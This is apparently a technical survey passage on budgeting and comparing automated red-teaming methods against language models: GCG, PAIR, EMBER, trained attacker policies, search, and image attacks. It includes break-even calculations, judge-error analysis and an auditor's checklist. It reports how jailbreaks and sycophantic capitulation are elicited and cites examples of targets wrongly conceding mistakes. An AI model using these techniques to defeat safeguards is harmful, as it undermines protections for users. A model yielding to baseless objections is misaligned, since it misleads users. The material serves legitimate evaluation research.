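Templates needed less compute to reach 50% success on all nine models. Measuring budget in compute rather than steps explains only part of this reversal, because compute to 50% also favors methods that improve quickly at first, while success after ten steps favors methods that end with a high success rate, even if they start slowly.

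GCG used the most compute in every case. On Qwen2.5 7B, it needed about ten times as much as PAIR to reach 50%. A run over all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, compared with half an hour to an hour for either of the other methods. But GCG ran for only ten steps with 128 candidates each, a total of 1,280 candidate prompts, while the usual run tries 256,000. The experiment therefore measures GCG's early progress and can't show how well it does in a full run.

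Measuring budgets in FLOPs can also make a large target look harder to elicit from than it is. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion versions of Qwen2.5, the compute GCG needed to reach 50% success rose 20-fold, while the compute templates needed rose 2.8-fold. Every pass through the larger model takes 14 times as much arithmetic, so GCG's compute would have risen even if the two models had been equally easy to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models resist gradient attacks better, and some of the difference is real, because GCG's success after ten steps also fell from 99% to 73%.

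Results at a single budget can mislead, even when the budget is measured in the right unit. Against PAIR, the ordinary Qwen3 4B resisted better than its safety-trained version at small budgets but worse at larger ones. Reporting success at several budgets shows such reversals.

A count of target queries leaves out any work done on another model. In one test, prompts optimized by GCG on a model with half a billion parameters succeeded on 15% of requests when sent to Qwen3 8B. All the gradient computation ran on the small model. An auditor who trains a policy on an open model and then runs it on a closed one has the same accounting problem, and should list the queries to each model separately.

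### Training queries and final tries

A policy's total budget includes every query that helped to produce it. If training takes T queries, and the auditor then makes k tries for each of n descriptions, she has used

$$\frac{T}{n}+k$$

queries per description. T should include failed runs, tests of settings and the choice of a checkpoint. The propensity bound in the curriculum study, for example, used settings that the researchers had picked from 17 trial runs.

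Failed runs can considerably raise the cost of getting a working policy. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński et al.) estimates that training a policy costs about $50 for one behavior and $200 for eight. When the policy was trained directly against Gemma 4 31B on eight behaviors, two of the three runs scored near zero. If a third of runs succeed, a working eight-behavior policy costs about $600 on average.

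She then needs two comparisons. To decide which method to use, she gives every method the same total budget, so a search or a plain sampler gets T/n + k tries per description. To find out which method writes better prompts, she gives every method the same k final tries after any training. A policy can easily win the second comparison and lose the first. The number of descriptions needed to justify the training is a separate calculation.

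### EMBER: three tasks and five targets

Huang and colleagues compared methods by the number of queries each sends to the target. They tested fixed benchmark prompts, a prompted Qwen3 4B, their general model trained offline on 140,000 conversations, and their specialized policies trained online by reinforcement learning, a method they call EMBER. One EMBER variant writes a single user message, and the other writes two, with the target replying in between.

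The objection task has 73 cases. The memory task has 20 conversations in which the user mentions a preference, such as a food allergy, that the target should respect later. Huang and colleagues selected these by hand from 113 in MultiChallenge, an existing benchmark. The third task is to elicit 574 harmful statements. The main targets were Mistral 7B v0.3, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. These are the averages over the five:

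| Method | Objections | Memory | Harmful statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark prompts | 4% | 25% | not tested |
| Prompted Qwen3 4B | 2% | 8% | 4% |
| Offline training | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| EMBER, one message | 42% | 15% | 77% |
| EMBER, two messages | 39% | 19% | 35% |
| Better EMBER variant on each target | 45% | 19% | 77% |

Huang and colleagues give the last row (45%, 19% and 77%) as their headline result. An auditor would have to train and score both variants against each target and keep the better one to get this result, so she should count the queries for both.

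The reported query count is a few thousand. The training settings call for 32 samples per case in each pass through the data. For the one-message variant, that makes about 1,900 queries on the memory task, 7,000 on the objection task and 18,000 on the harmful statements. The reported count includes only unique queries, so it is lower if the policy repeats itself. In these experiments the target always gave its most probable response, so an auditor could store the answer to a repeated prompt and reuse it. With random sampling, she would have to query the target each time.

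The success rates are for single tries and don't account for the queries used in training. On Llama, the prompted model succeeded on one of the 73 objection cases, or 1.4%, and the one-message policy on 46%. But the 7,000 training queries would have allowed the prompted model 96 tries per case. If all the cases were equally hard, 96 tries would elicit the behavior in 74% of them. If the prompted model can only ever succeed on one case, the figure stays at 1.4%. Huang and colleagues didn't run this test, so their results show that training makes a single try much more effective, but not which method elicits the behavior in more cases with the same total number of queries.

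Offline training used 10 to 100 times as many queries as online training and usually succeeded less often. Because all tasks share these queries, the researchers expect that offline training might become more efficient with more than 100 test objectives. That would help only with behaviors it can elicit at all.

### Where the fixed tests won

On the memory task, the benchmark's own prompts beat EMBER on three of the five targets:

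| Target | Fixed prompts | Better EMBER variant |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 40% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35% | 20% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 5% | 16% |

The fixed prompts had the higher average even though they needed no training queries. According to the paper's abstract, static tests find "few or even no failure cases", which matches the results on the objection task but not on this one. But with only 20 conversations, a 40% rate is eight failures and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 64%, so the gap on any one target could be chance.

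One possible reason the tasks differ is that a good memory question has to fit the user's particular preference. In one published success, the user has a shellfish allergy, the policy asks for easy seafood dishes, and Qwen3 8B recommends shrimp. A policy that settles on one general pattern will find fewer such questions than people who design one for each conversation. But a blunt objection can work equally well whether the subject is tennis or geography.

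The fixed objection tests succeeded on 21% of cases with Mistral but on no more than 1.4% with any of the four newer targets. About 85% of these tests use one of three mild expressions of doubt, such as "Are you sure?" Newer models may have learned to resist mild doubt while still giving in to harsher objections.

The trained policies succeeded partly by being more direct than the auditor would want. Against Llama, every objection from the one-message policy told the model that it was wrong and ordered it to acknowledge the mistake, and the scoring program looks for such acknowledgments. In one published example that the program counts as a success, Llama admits a mistake about the speed of the binary search algorithm, then repeats its original answer for the average case. The auditor had a rule against telling the target what to say. If she applied it here, EMBER's success rate on Llama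 would probably fall.

She also has to give each method a fair chance to use good instructions. In a test on Mistral, having the policy name a strategy before writing its message raised success from about 40% to almost 80%. When its instructions left out the objective, so that only the reward indicated what to do, success stayed below 10%. Adding example strategies did not raise success further. If changes to the instructions matter this much for the trained policy, she should tune the prompted baseline's instructions just as much before concluding that it is weaker.

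### Reinforcement learning against search over kinds of query

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, compared three ways to find categories of query that make a model break a principle of its intended character: reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and random sampling. Each method had the same budget of 102,400 target queries. One such category is requests in Chinese for a short, casual essay about the Spring Festival. Claude Sonnet 4 often answered these with fond memories of a childhood in China, which broke the principle that the assistant should not imply that it has a life history.

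One model writes a category, and a second writes realistic queries that belong to it. The target answers 16 of them, and a reward model scores how badly each answer breaks the principle. The category's score is the average of these 16 scores. The reinforcement learning method trains the model that writes the categories. It uses 256 target queries per update, so the budget allows 400 updates.

The search leaves all models unchanged. It keeps the five highest-scoring queries so far and asks Claude 3.7 Sonnet for five statements that describe what those queries have in common. It then tests queries that fit some or all of the statements, along with queries from random categories, and updates its list of five. Fifteen searches run in parallel, and the best category from any of them counts as the result.

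On Llama 3.1 8B, both methods beat random sampling for all 12 principles, and reinforcement learning finished with the higher score on 11 of them. The search did better early on, and Rahn and colleagues note that its speed advantage is clearest when the query budget is small. An auditor limited to a short run would therefore choose the search, but with the full budget would usually choose reinforcement learning.

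The advantage at the end was less consistent across targets. Across 16 combinations of four targets and four principles, reinforcement learning did better in 11 and the search in 5. Each score is an average of three runs, and some gaps are too small to mean much. For illegal activity on GPT-4.1 mini, for example, the scores were 2.4 and 2.1, with standard errors of 0.8 and 0.7.

The experiment compares two ways of directing effort at one behavior at a time. Neither method is an amortized policy. Rahn and colleagues train the category writer, but they give it no description of the behavior and retrain it for every principle and every target.

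The 102,400 queries also don't include the preparation. The researchers collected 1.4 million user messages and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write ten descriptive statements about each. They used these to fine-tune the two writing models, then trained a separate reward model for each principle. All three methods rely on this preparation, so leaving it out doesn't favor any of them, but a comparison with an outside method would have to include it. The search also requires calls to Claude in every round, while reinforcement learning requires updates to an 8-billion-parameter model, so the two could rank differently by dollar cost than by number of queries.

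The scores call for caution because the reward model that guided the methods also measured the result, so a method could gain by finding the reward model's mistakes. The comparison also used the score without the filter against queries that openly ask for bad behavior, which the researchers added when they looked for surprising failures. When a run scores thousands of categories on 16 queries each, the winning category will tend to be one that was lucky in its sample. An auditor running such a comparison should score each method's winner again on fresh queries.

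### How judge errors grow with the number of tries

If a judge wrongly accepts a share f of failed responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in k tries follows the pass@k formula, with f in place of p. An error rate of 1% hardly affects the measured success rate per try, but it can invalidate a test of whether any try succeeded. The last column assumes the target never shows any of the auditor's 40 behaviors.

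| Tries per description | Chance of a false success at f = 1% | Descriptions wrongly counted as elicited, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 or 1 |
| 25 | 22% | 9 |
| 256 | 92% | 37 |

A judge that wrongly accepts about 1% of failures can look very good in validation. Huang and colleagues checked 201 verdicts on the memory task by hand. The judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that were real successes, was 94%, and it caught 83% of the real successes. If a fifth of the 201 responses were real successes, it wrongly accepted about 1.3% of the failures. The same judge would have much lower precision on a rare behavior, because there would be far more failures for each real success.

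To keep the chance of a false success below 5% at 256 tries, the judge's false-positive rate f would have to be about one in 5,000. It's easier to retest each apparently successful prompt. The auditor can send it to the target ten more times and require at least two successes. A prompt that works 30% of the time passes this test 85% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent, a prompt that never works passes 0.4% of the time, and the chance of a false success at 256 tries falls from 92% to about 1%.

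Retesting doesn't help if the judge consistently misjudges a certain kind of response, as the program did with Llama's apology. Search and training make such mistakes more likely, since both favor prompts that score well, whatever the reason. She therefore needs a final judge that wasn't used in the search, and a person to read at least one success for every description she reports as elicited.

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* measured how much its results depended on the judge. Five other models rescored a sample of responses from the final tests, as did the original judge, gpt-oss-120b. Pairs of different judges agreed on success or failure in 77.7% to 89.6% of cases. The original judge's two runs agreed in 92.9%.

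Random changes of verdict mostly average out over thousands of tries, but systematic disagreement between judges does not. The judges differed in how closely they checked technical correctness, so a method that produces fluent but flawed answers would do better with some judges than with others. Agreement figures can also overstate how reliable the judges are, because two judges that each independently accept 10% of responses at random will agree 82% of the time. Burzyński and colleagues add that even full agreement wouldn't establish that the verdicts are correct, and that confidence in them would probably require human experts.

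Their lowest success rates are the most sensitive to judge error. In two settings, the curriculum's rate was 0.3% or 0.4%, which is two or three accepted responses in 768 tries. If the other methods scored zero, the comparison may depend on a couple of verdicts. A few wrong verdicts would barely change a rate of 50% or 60%.

### Counting distinct failures

A success rate treats a hundred copies of one failure like a hundred different ones. If the auditor wants to tell a developer what to fix, she also needs coverage, the number of distinct failures a method finds within its budget. When each try finds failure j with probability p_j, the expected number after N tries is

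$$D(N)=\sum_j\big[1-(1-p_j)^N\big]$$

Suppose a policy succeeds on half its tries and a sampler on only 5%, so the policy's success rate is ten times higher. If the policy always finds the same failure, while the sampler's successes are spread evenly over ten, then after 256 tries each the policy will have found one failure and the sampler is expected to have found about seven.

EMBER comes close to this extreme. Huang and colleagues examined three targets for patterns, and on each one, all the objections from the one-message policy followed a single pattern. Their offline model wrote more varied prompts but succeeded less often. Policies trained on a single case learned different patterns from one another, so an auditor could pool several of them to find more kinds of failure. However, some of these patterns rarely worked on other cases, and training on all 73 cases at once used queries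 more efficiently. The two-message variant also found new failures in the later turn, even on targets where its success rate was lower.

Attack prompts can become more varied without succeeding less often. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) describes a method that writes them from the viewpoint of invented people. When these people were expert testers, the prompts were more varied than the baseline's and succeeded about 45% more often. When they were ordinary users, and the method used no other source of variation, the prompts were also more varied than the baseline's but succeeded less often.

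Varied prompts are only an indirect sign of varied failures. Ten differently worded objections may all exploit the target's readiness to apologize, and a single wording may reveal separate gaps in its knowledge of tennis and geography. The auditor should group failures by what went wrong in the response, using a rule she sets before seeing which method produced each response.

How often users would encounter a failure also matters. Rahn and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tended to produce very specific categories, sometimes with ten or more conditions, while the search produced categories with no more than five. If a narrow category makes up one in 10 million user queries and fails 90% of the time, it causes 90 failures per billion queries. A broad category that makes up one in 10,000 queries and fails only 10% of the time causes 10,000 failures per billion. The narrow category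 would have the higher average score, but the developer would have more reason to fix the broad one.

### A checklist for the comparison

1. Fix the target's version and settings, the rubrics, and the rule for telling failures apart before running any method.
2. Pick the unit that is scarcest for the audit, and record the other four as well.
3. Include old fixed tests and repeated sampling, and spend as much effort on their instructions as on the policy's.
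4. Count every query used for training, tuning and failed runs, and list queries to other models separately.
5. Give sampling and search the policy's full budget in one comparison, and give all methods the same number of final tries in another.
6. Score the policy on behaviors it hasn't trained on.
7. Report success at several budgets, with a separate result for each training run.
8. Use a final judge that didn't guide training or search, and estimate how often it accepts failures.
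9. Retest apparent successes, and have a person read at least one for each behavior.
10. Report the number of distinct failures next to the success rate, with an estimate of how often ordinary users would meet them.

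## Deciding whether to train, search or do both

Whether training a policy pays off depends on how many behaviors it will serve. Let T be the cost of training, s the cost of running the trained policy on one behavior, and S the cost of one search, all in the same unit. For n behaviors, the policy costs T + ns and the searches cost nS, so training is cheaper when

$$n>\frac{T}{S-s}$$

If training costs $200, the policy's final tries cost $1 per behavior and a search costs $5, training pays above 50 behaviors.

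The two methods rarely succeed equally often. Suppose the policy elicits a share q_p of the behaviors and search elicits a share q_s. The cost per behavior elicited is (T + ns)/(n q_p) for the policy and S/q_s for search, and these are equal at

$$n^{*}=\frac{T}{S\,q_p/q_s-s}$$

At the same prices, a policy that elicits twice as many behaviors as search saves money when there are more than 22 behaviors to elicit, and one that elicits half as many saves money when there are more than 133. If a policy elicits only a fifth as many, the denominator is zero. Its final tries cost as much per success as search, so it wouldn't save money even if the training were free. Whenever the denominator is zero or negative, the training never pays for itself, however many behaviors there are to elicit.

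The general model that Huang and colleagues trained on 140,000 conversations elicited nothing on their memory task, so no amount of reuse would justify training it for behaviors like that one. On objections it reached 10%, compared with 42% for policies that each took about 7,000 queries. At those rates, the general model would have to be used on about 84 objectives to match the policies' success per query, which is close to the researchers' rough estimate of 100.

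Cost per behavior elicited is a poor guide when the auditor needs results on particular behaviors. A policy that elicits only 10 of her 40 target behaviors may have the lowest cost per behavior and still miss the ones the developer most wants to know about.

### New versions of the target

Suppose the auditor has to test V versions of the target over time. If she retrains the policy for each one, she pays VT for training, and she needs more than T/(S − s) behaviors on every version. If the original policy keeps working, she pays T once and needs only a fraction 1/V as many. In between, each update might cost a share ρ of the original training, and training then pays when

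$$n>\frac{T\,[1+\rho(V-1)]}{V(S-s)}$$

With the prices above and six versions, she needs more than 50 behaviors per version if she retrains fully, more than 29 if each update costs half as much as the original training, and more than 8 if she never has to retrain.

These figures assume that the policy's success rate doesn't fall, but it may, especially if the developer trains each new version on the policy's prompts, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red's attacks. Later searches can also take less effort, because the auditor can start by replaying the prompts that worked on the last version.

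### Joint training against separate training

In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, a training run for one behavior cost about $50 and a joint run for eight cost about $200. The alternative to joint training here is a separate run for each behavior, so S is $50 plus the cost of the final tries. Both routes need the same final tries, so that cost cancels out, and joint training is cheaper for more than 200/50 = 4 behaviors. Eight separate runs would have cost about $400.

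One run for a single behavior against Gemma 4 31B cost $68: $35 for 11 hours on two GPUs to run the target, $27 to run and train the policy, and $6 for the judge. When three runs shared the GPUs, each cost about $45. The modified version of Gemma that begins the curriculum cost another $25, but every run against Gemma can reuse it.

The break-even point of four is largely due to the training settings, since a joint run against Gemma with the propensity bound makes four times as many tries as a single-behavior run. With these settings, a joint run on 20 behaviors would use about as much compute as one on eight, but each behavior would get fewer tries.

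The comparison covers only prices. The researchers chose especially hard requests for the single-behavior runs, so the success rates from the two kinds of run can't serve as q_p and q_s. The runs also had a fixed length. An auditor who stopped a single-behavior run on an easy request after a quarter of its steps would pay about $12.50, and joint training would then be cheaper only above 16 behaviors.

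Joint training saves much more on behaviors outside its training set. The 256 final tries for each behavior cost $0.53, so testing a joint policy on the 39 held-out requests cost about $21. Training a separate policy for each request would have cost about $1,950 in total. The joint policies trained with the curriculum or the bound succeeded in 44% to 63% of their tries on these requests, although many of the requests were easy to begin with.

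### Training against a cheap search

Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, calculated a break-even point for tests that combine text with a generated image. They trained a model to write both the text and the instructions for the image generator, and compared the compute it used with that of an existing search. They measured all compute in token-equivalents, which convert the arithmetic for an image into the number of tokens a language model could process with the same amount of arithmetic.

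Training took 6.34 billion token-equivalents. Search used 2.13 million per case and the trained model used 1.42 million, a saving of about 0.71 million, so training breaks even at about 8,900 cases. Over the 11,760 cases tested, training reduced the total token-equivalents used by 8.1%. However many cases are run, the reduction cannot exceed one third, which is the trained model's saving per case.

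Images account for almost all of this, at about 700,000 token-equivalents each. The search makes three images per case and the trained model makes two, so each case saves one image. Training used about 8,800 images, so it takes nearly 9,000 cases to make up for it. The saving also depends on these fixed image counts, since neither method stopped at its first success.

Cui and colleagues ran 1,680 test cases in each of seven settings (three targets and four added defenses), for a total of 11,760, and used the same trained model throughout. For just one setting, training and using the model would have taken about 2.4 times the resources of search.

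| | *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to the trained policy | A training run for each behavior | A search that makes three images per case |
| Training cost, as a multiple of that alternative | 4 | About 3,000 |
| Share of the alternative's cost that the policy saves | Nearly all | One third |
| Break-even point | 4 behaviors | About 8,900 cases |

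The answers differ so much because the alternatives take very different amounts of work. A single-behavior training run makes 25,600 tries, so avoiding even a few such runs offsets a joint one, while replacing a search that makes only three images saves little. The units also differ, because many of the cases in the vision-language tests are examples of the same behavior, while the auditor's 40 descriptions are all different behaviors.

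### Forty behaviors

For her own estimate, the auditor can borrow prices from the curriculum experiments: $200 for joint training and about $0.002 for each judged response. She plans 256 final tries per behavior, so s is $0.53 and the policy costs $221 for all 40. For refinement, she assumes that the attacker model handles 2,000 tokens per try at $20 per million. If every method elicits the same behaviors, the comparison is:

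| Alternative for each behavior | Cost per behavior | Cost for 40 | Policy is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 sampled tries | $0.53 | $21 | Never |
| 100 refined tries | $4.20 | $168 | 55 behaviors |
| 5,120 sampled tries | $10.60 | $424 | 20 behaviors |
| A separate training run and 256 final tries | $50.53 | $2,021 | 5 behaviors |

With 40 behaviors, she should train a policy only if the alternative is a large sample or a separate training run. If only one in three joint runs produces a working policy, T rises to $600 and the values in the last column become "never", 164, 60 and 13.

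Success rates can change the result. Suppose the policy elicits 32 of the 40 behaviors and refinement elicits 16. The policy then costs $6.91 per behavior elicited, and refinement costs $10.50. The break-even point against refinement falls from 55 behaviors to 26.

She won't know these rates before she trains, but she can measure the rate for sampling by making 256 tries on every behavior, for $21 in total. Only the behaviors that sampling misses then count toward n. If it misses 12, refining prompts for those 12 costs about $50, while training a policy and running it on them costs about $206. She could still include the easy behaviors in the training, since they may help the policy learn, but they no longer help justify its cost. A first pass of 5,120 tries on all 40 behaviors would defeat the purpose, because it would cost more than training a policy.

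Closed models make training more expensive. A joint run with these settings needs about 102,400 responses, which cost $1,024 at $0.01 each, not counting the cost of the policy or the judge. The break-even point against refinement would rise to roughly 500 behaviors.

If she wants five distinct failures for each behavior, she may need five searches, which raises the cost of refinement to $21 per behavior. The policy is then cheaper for 10 or more behaviors, provided its 256 tries include five distinct failures.

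Her list may also keep growing. If she can't predict its length, she can search for each new behavior until she has covered T/(S − s) of them, then train a policy for the rest. If search and the policy have equal success rates, she never spends more than twice what she would have spent had she known the length in advance. If the list ends before she trains, she has spent less than she would have by training. If it continues, she spends T more than if she had trained at the start. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after the choice between renting skis each day and buying a pair.

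### Searching only where the policy fails

A policy that misses some behaviors can still reduce the number of searches. Suppose the auditor runs it on the whole list and searches only for the behaviors it fails to elicit. She pays T + ns + n(1 − q_p)S, which is less than the cost of searching for everything when

$$n>\frac{T}{q_pS-s}$$

If the policy elicits 32 of the 40 behaviors and she does a separate training run for each of the other eight, the total is about $625 instead of $2,021. If the fallback is refinement at $4.20, the combination saves money only for 71 or more behaviors. Both figures assume that the behaviors the policy fails to elicit are no harder than the rest, which is probably too optimistic.

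She should also give the policy enough final tries before she falls back on search. On one hard request in the curriculum experiments, policies trained for that request alone succeeded in 0.4% of tries, but their pass@32 was 11%. On another, the success rate per try was 11.5% and pass@32 was 65%. Thirty-two tries cost about seven cents, compared with $50 for a training run. With grey-box access, she can also rank the prompts by the target's token probabilities, as Li and colleagues did with 25 prompts per item.

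Statisticians combine trained networks with slower methods in much the same way. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) describes a procedure that keeps a network's samples when they pass a diagnostic for accuracy and otherwise tries to correct them by reweighting. If reweighting fails, the procedure uses the network's samples as starting points for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower and more accurate sampling method. Running this method separately on every dataset in the experiments would have taken about 10 days on a graphics processor.

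The diagnostic sometimes accepts poor samples. The auditor can check more directly by sending each prompt to the target and reading the response. But her judge can also be wrong, and a false success would keep a behavior from reaching the search stage. She should retest the policy's successes before taking those behaviors off the list.

### Starting the search from the policy's output

The policy can help even on behaviors it fails to elicit, if its prompts give a search a better starting point. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on images. The attack makes small changes to a picture so that a vision-language model describes a different, chosen picture. It usually starts from random noise and improves it over hundreds of gradient steps, using open image encoders because the target's gradients are unavailable. The researchers trained a small network to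 produce the changes directly, then used its output as the attack's starting point.

The table shows average success on six open models for their strongest attack, after 300 steps from each starting point:

| Test pictures | Network alone | Attack from random noise | Attack from the network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures from the training classes | 53.4% | 61.6% | 69.0% |
| Classes absent from training | 40.8% | 58.8% | 66.6% |
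| A different dataset | 19.9% | 43.0% | 52.0% |

The network alone succeeded far less often on unfamiliar pictures, but it was just as useful as a starting point for search, adding 7.4 points on familiar classes, 7.8 on new classes and 9.0 on the other dataset. An auditor whose policy does badly on held-out behaviors might therefore still be able to start a search from its prompts.

Much of the gain was in speed. On familiar classes, 50 steps starting from the network's output reached 63.4%, slightly better than 300 steps starting from noise. After 600 steps, the lead had shrunk to 3.4 points. Across all three sets of pictures, the lead after 600 steps ranged from 1.7 to 4.1 points depending on the model, and for two of the six models it could have been due to chance.

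For a search that starts from the policy's output and uses S_w compute, the break-even point is T/(S − S_w − s). Shahgir and colleagues put theirs at about 22,000 pictures for a compute-heavy version of the attack, which uses five encoders and where the network saves about 200 of 300 steps. The version in the table uses three encoders and needs about a sixteenth as much compute. If the network saves 250 steps there, the break-even point is about 280,000 pictures.

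The network's success also depended on the conditions it was trained under. When the researchers halved the size of the changes allowed, adjusting the network's output to fit the new limit gave at most 5.3% success, while a retrained network reached 22.1%.

The starting point matters in searches over text. AutoDAN's genetic search did much better when it started from a handwritten prompt than from a plain instruction. Prompts may still not behave like images, since a search can't adjust a word by a small amount.

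Some text methods already use a trained model in this role. *Was it Slander?* (2024) describes searches for an input that produces a given output, starting from random text, a copy of the output, or inputs written by a trained inverse model. An auditor could compare the same three starting points to check whether her policy helps a search more than copying the wanted response into the prompt does. *GASP* (2024) trains a generator on prompt endings written by another language model, then adapts it to a particular target. The endings don't work reliably on every target, but they are meant to narrow the later search.

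### Training on the results of searches

The auditor can also search first and use the successes to train a generator. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) trained a small network to produce strings like the 1,686 that GCG, the gradient search, had found against three small open models. An auditor can attach the network's strings to any request without a new search.

Rajput and Subramanyam's generator takes 0.04 seconds per prompt, compared with 3.46 seconds for another trained generator, so the difference is not the speedup over search. These times also exclude the searches that produced the training data. If each string took a standard GCG run of 256,000 forward passes, the whole set took about 430 million. Rajput and Subramanyam used a public dataset, so they didn't have to run these searches, but an auditor studying unusual behaviors would have to run her own.

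They also give a bound on how much success the generator can lose. If J(s) is the success rate of a string s across requests, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_\theta}[J(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_A}[J(s)]\big|\ \le\ \|p_\theta-p_A\|_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

Here p_θ is the generator's distribution, p_A is the distribution of the strings in the training data, and the right-hand side is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. If the training strings succeed 30% of the time and the distance is 0.1, the generator succeeds between 20% and 40% of the time. But p_A covers only the training strings, so a generator that writes only new strings is at distance 1 from it, and the bound then allows any success rate. The bound is narrow only for a generator that mostly repeats its training data, so evidence that new strings succeed has to come from experiments.

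This generator takes no description as input, and its training strings all elicit one behavior, complying with a harmful request. To cover 40 different behaviors, the auditor would need to train on pairs of behavior descriptions and successful prompts. If she has already searched for some of those behaviors, she can start the dataset with the successful prompts she found.

### Choosing a method

The table assumes that the auditor has already tried plain sampling and is deciding what to do about the behaviors it missed.

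| | Search for each behavior | Train a policy | Combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of behaviors left | Below the break-even point | Above it, or likely to pass it as the list grows | Above it, but the policy misses behaviors that matter |
| Access to the target | Text only, with a tight query limit | Text only with a large query budget, or access to the weights | Text only, but a similar open model is available for training |
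| Rarity | Too rare for a training signal, with no easier behaviors or targets to learn from | Rare, but easier behaviors, a curriculum or a propensity bound can provide a signal | Rare, with a few successful searches to train on |
| Target turnover | Frequent, with full retraining for each version | Frequent, but the policy keeps working or needs only a small update | Frequent, and the old policy still gives searches a good start |
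| Need for coverage | One working prompt per behavior is enough | Many prompts per behavior, from a policy that has stayed varied | Many distinct failures, from several policies and searches |
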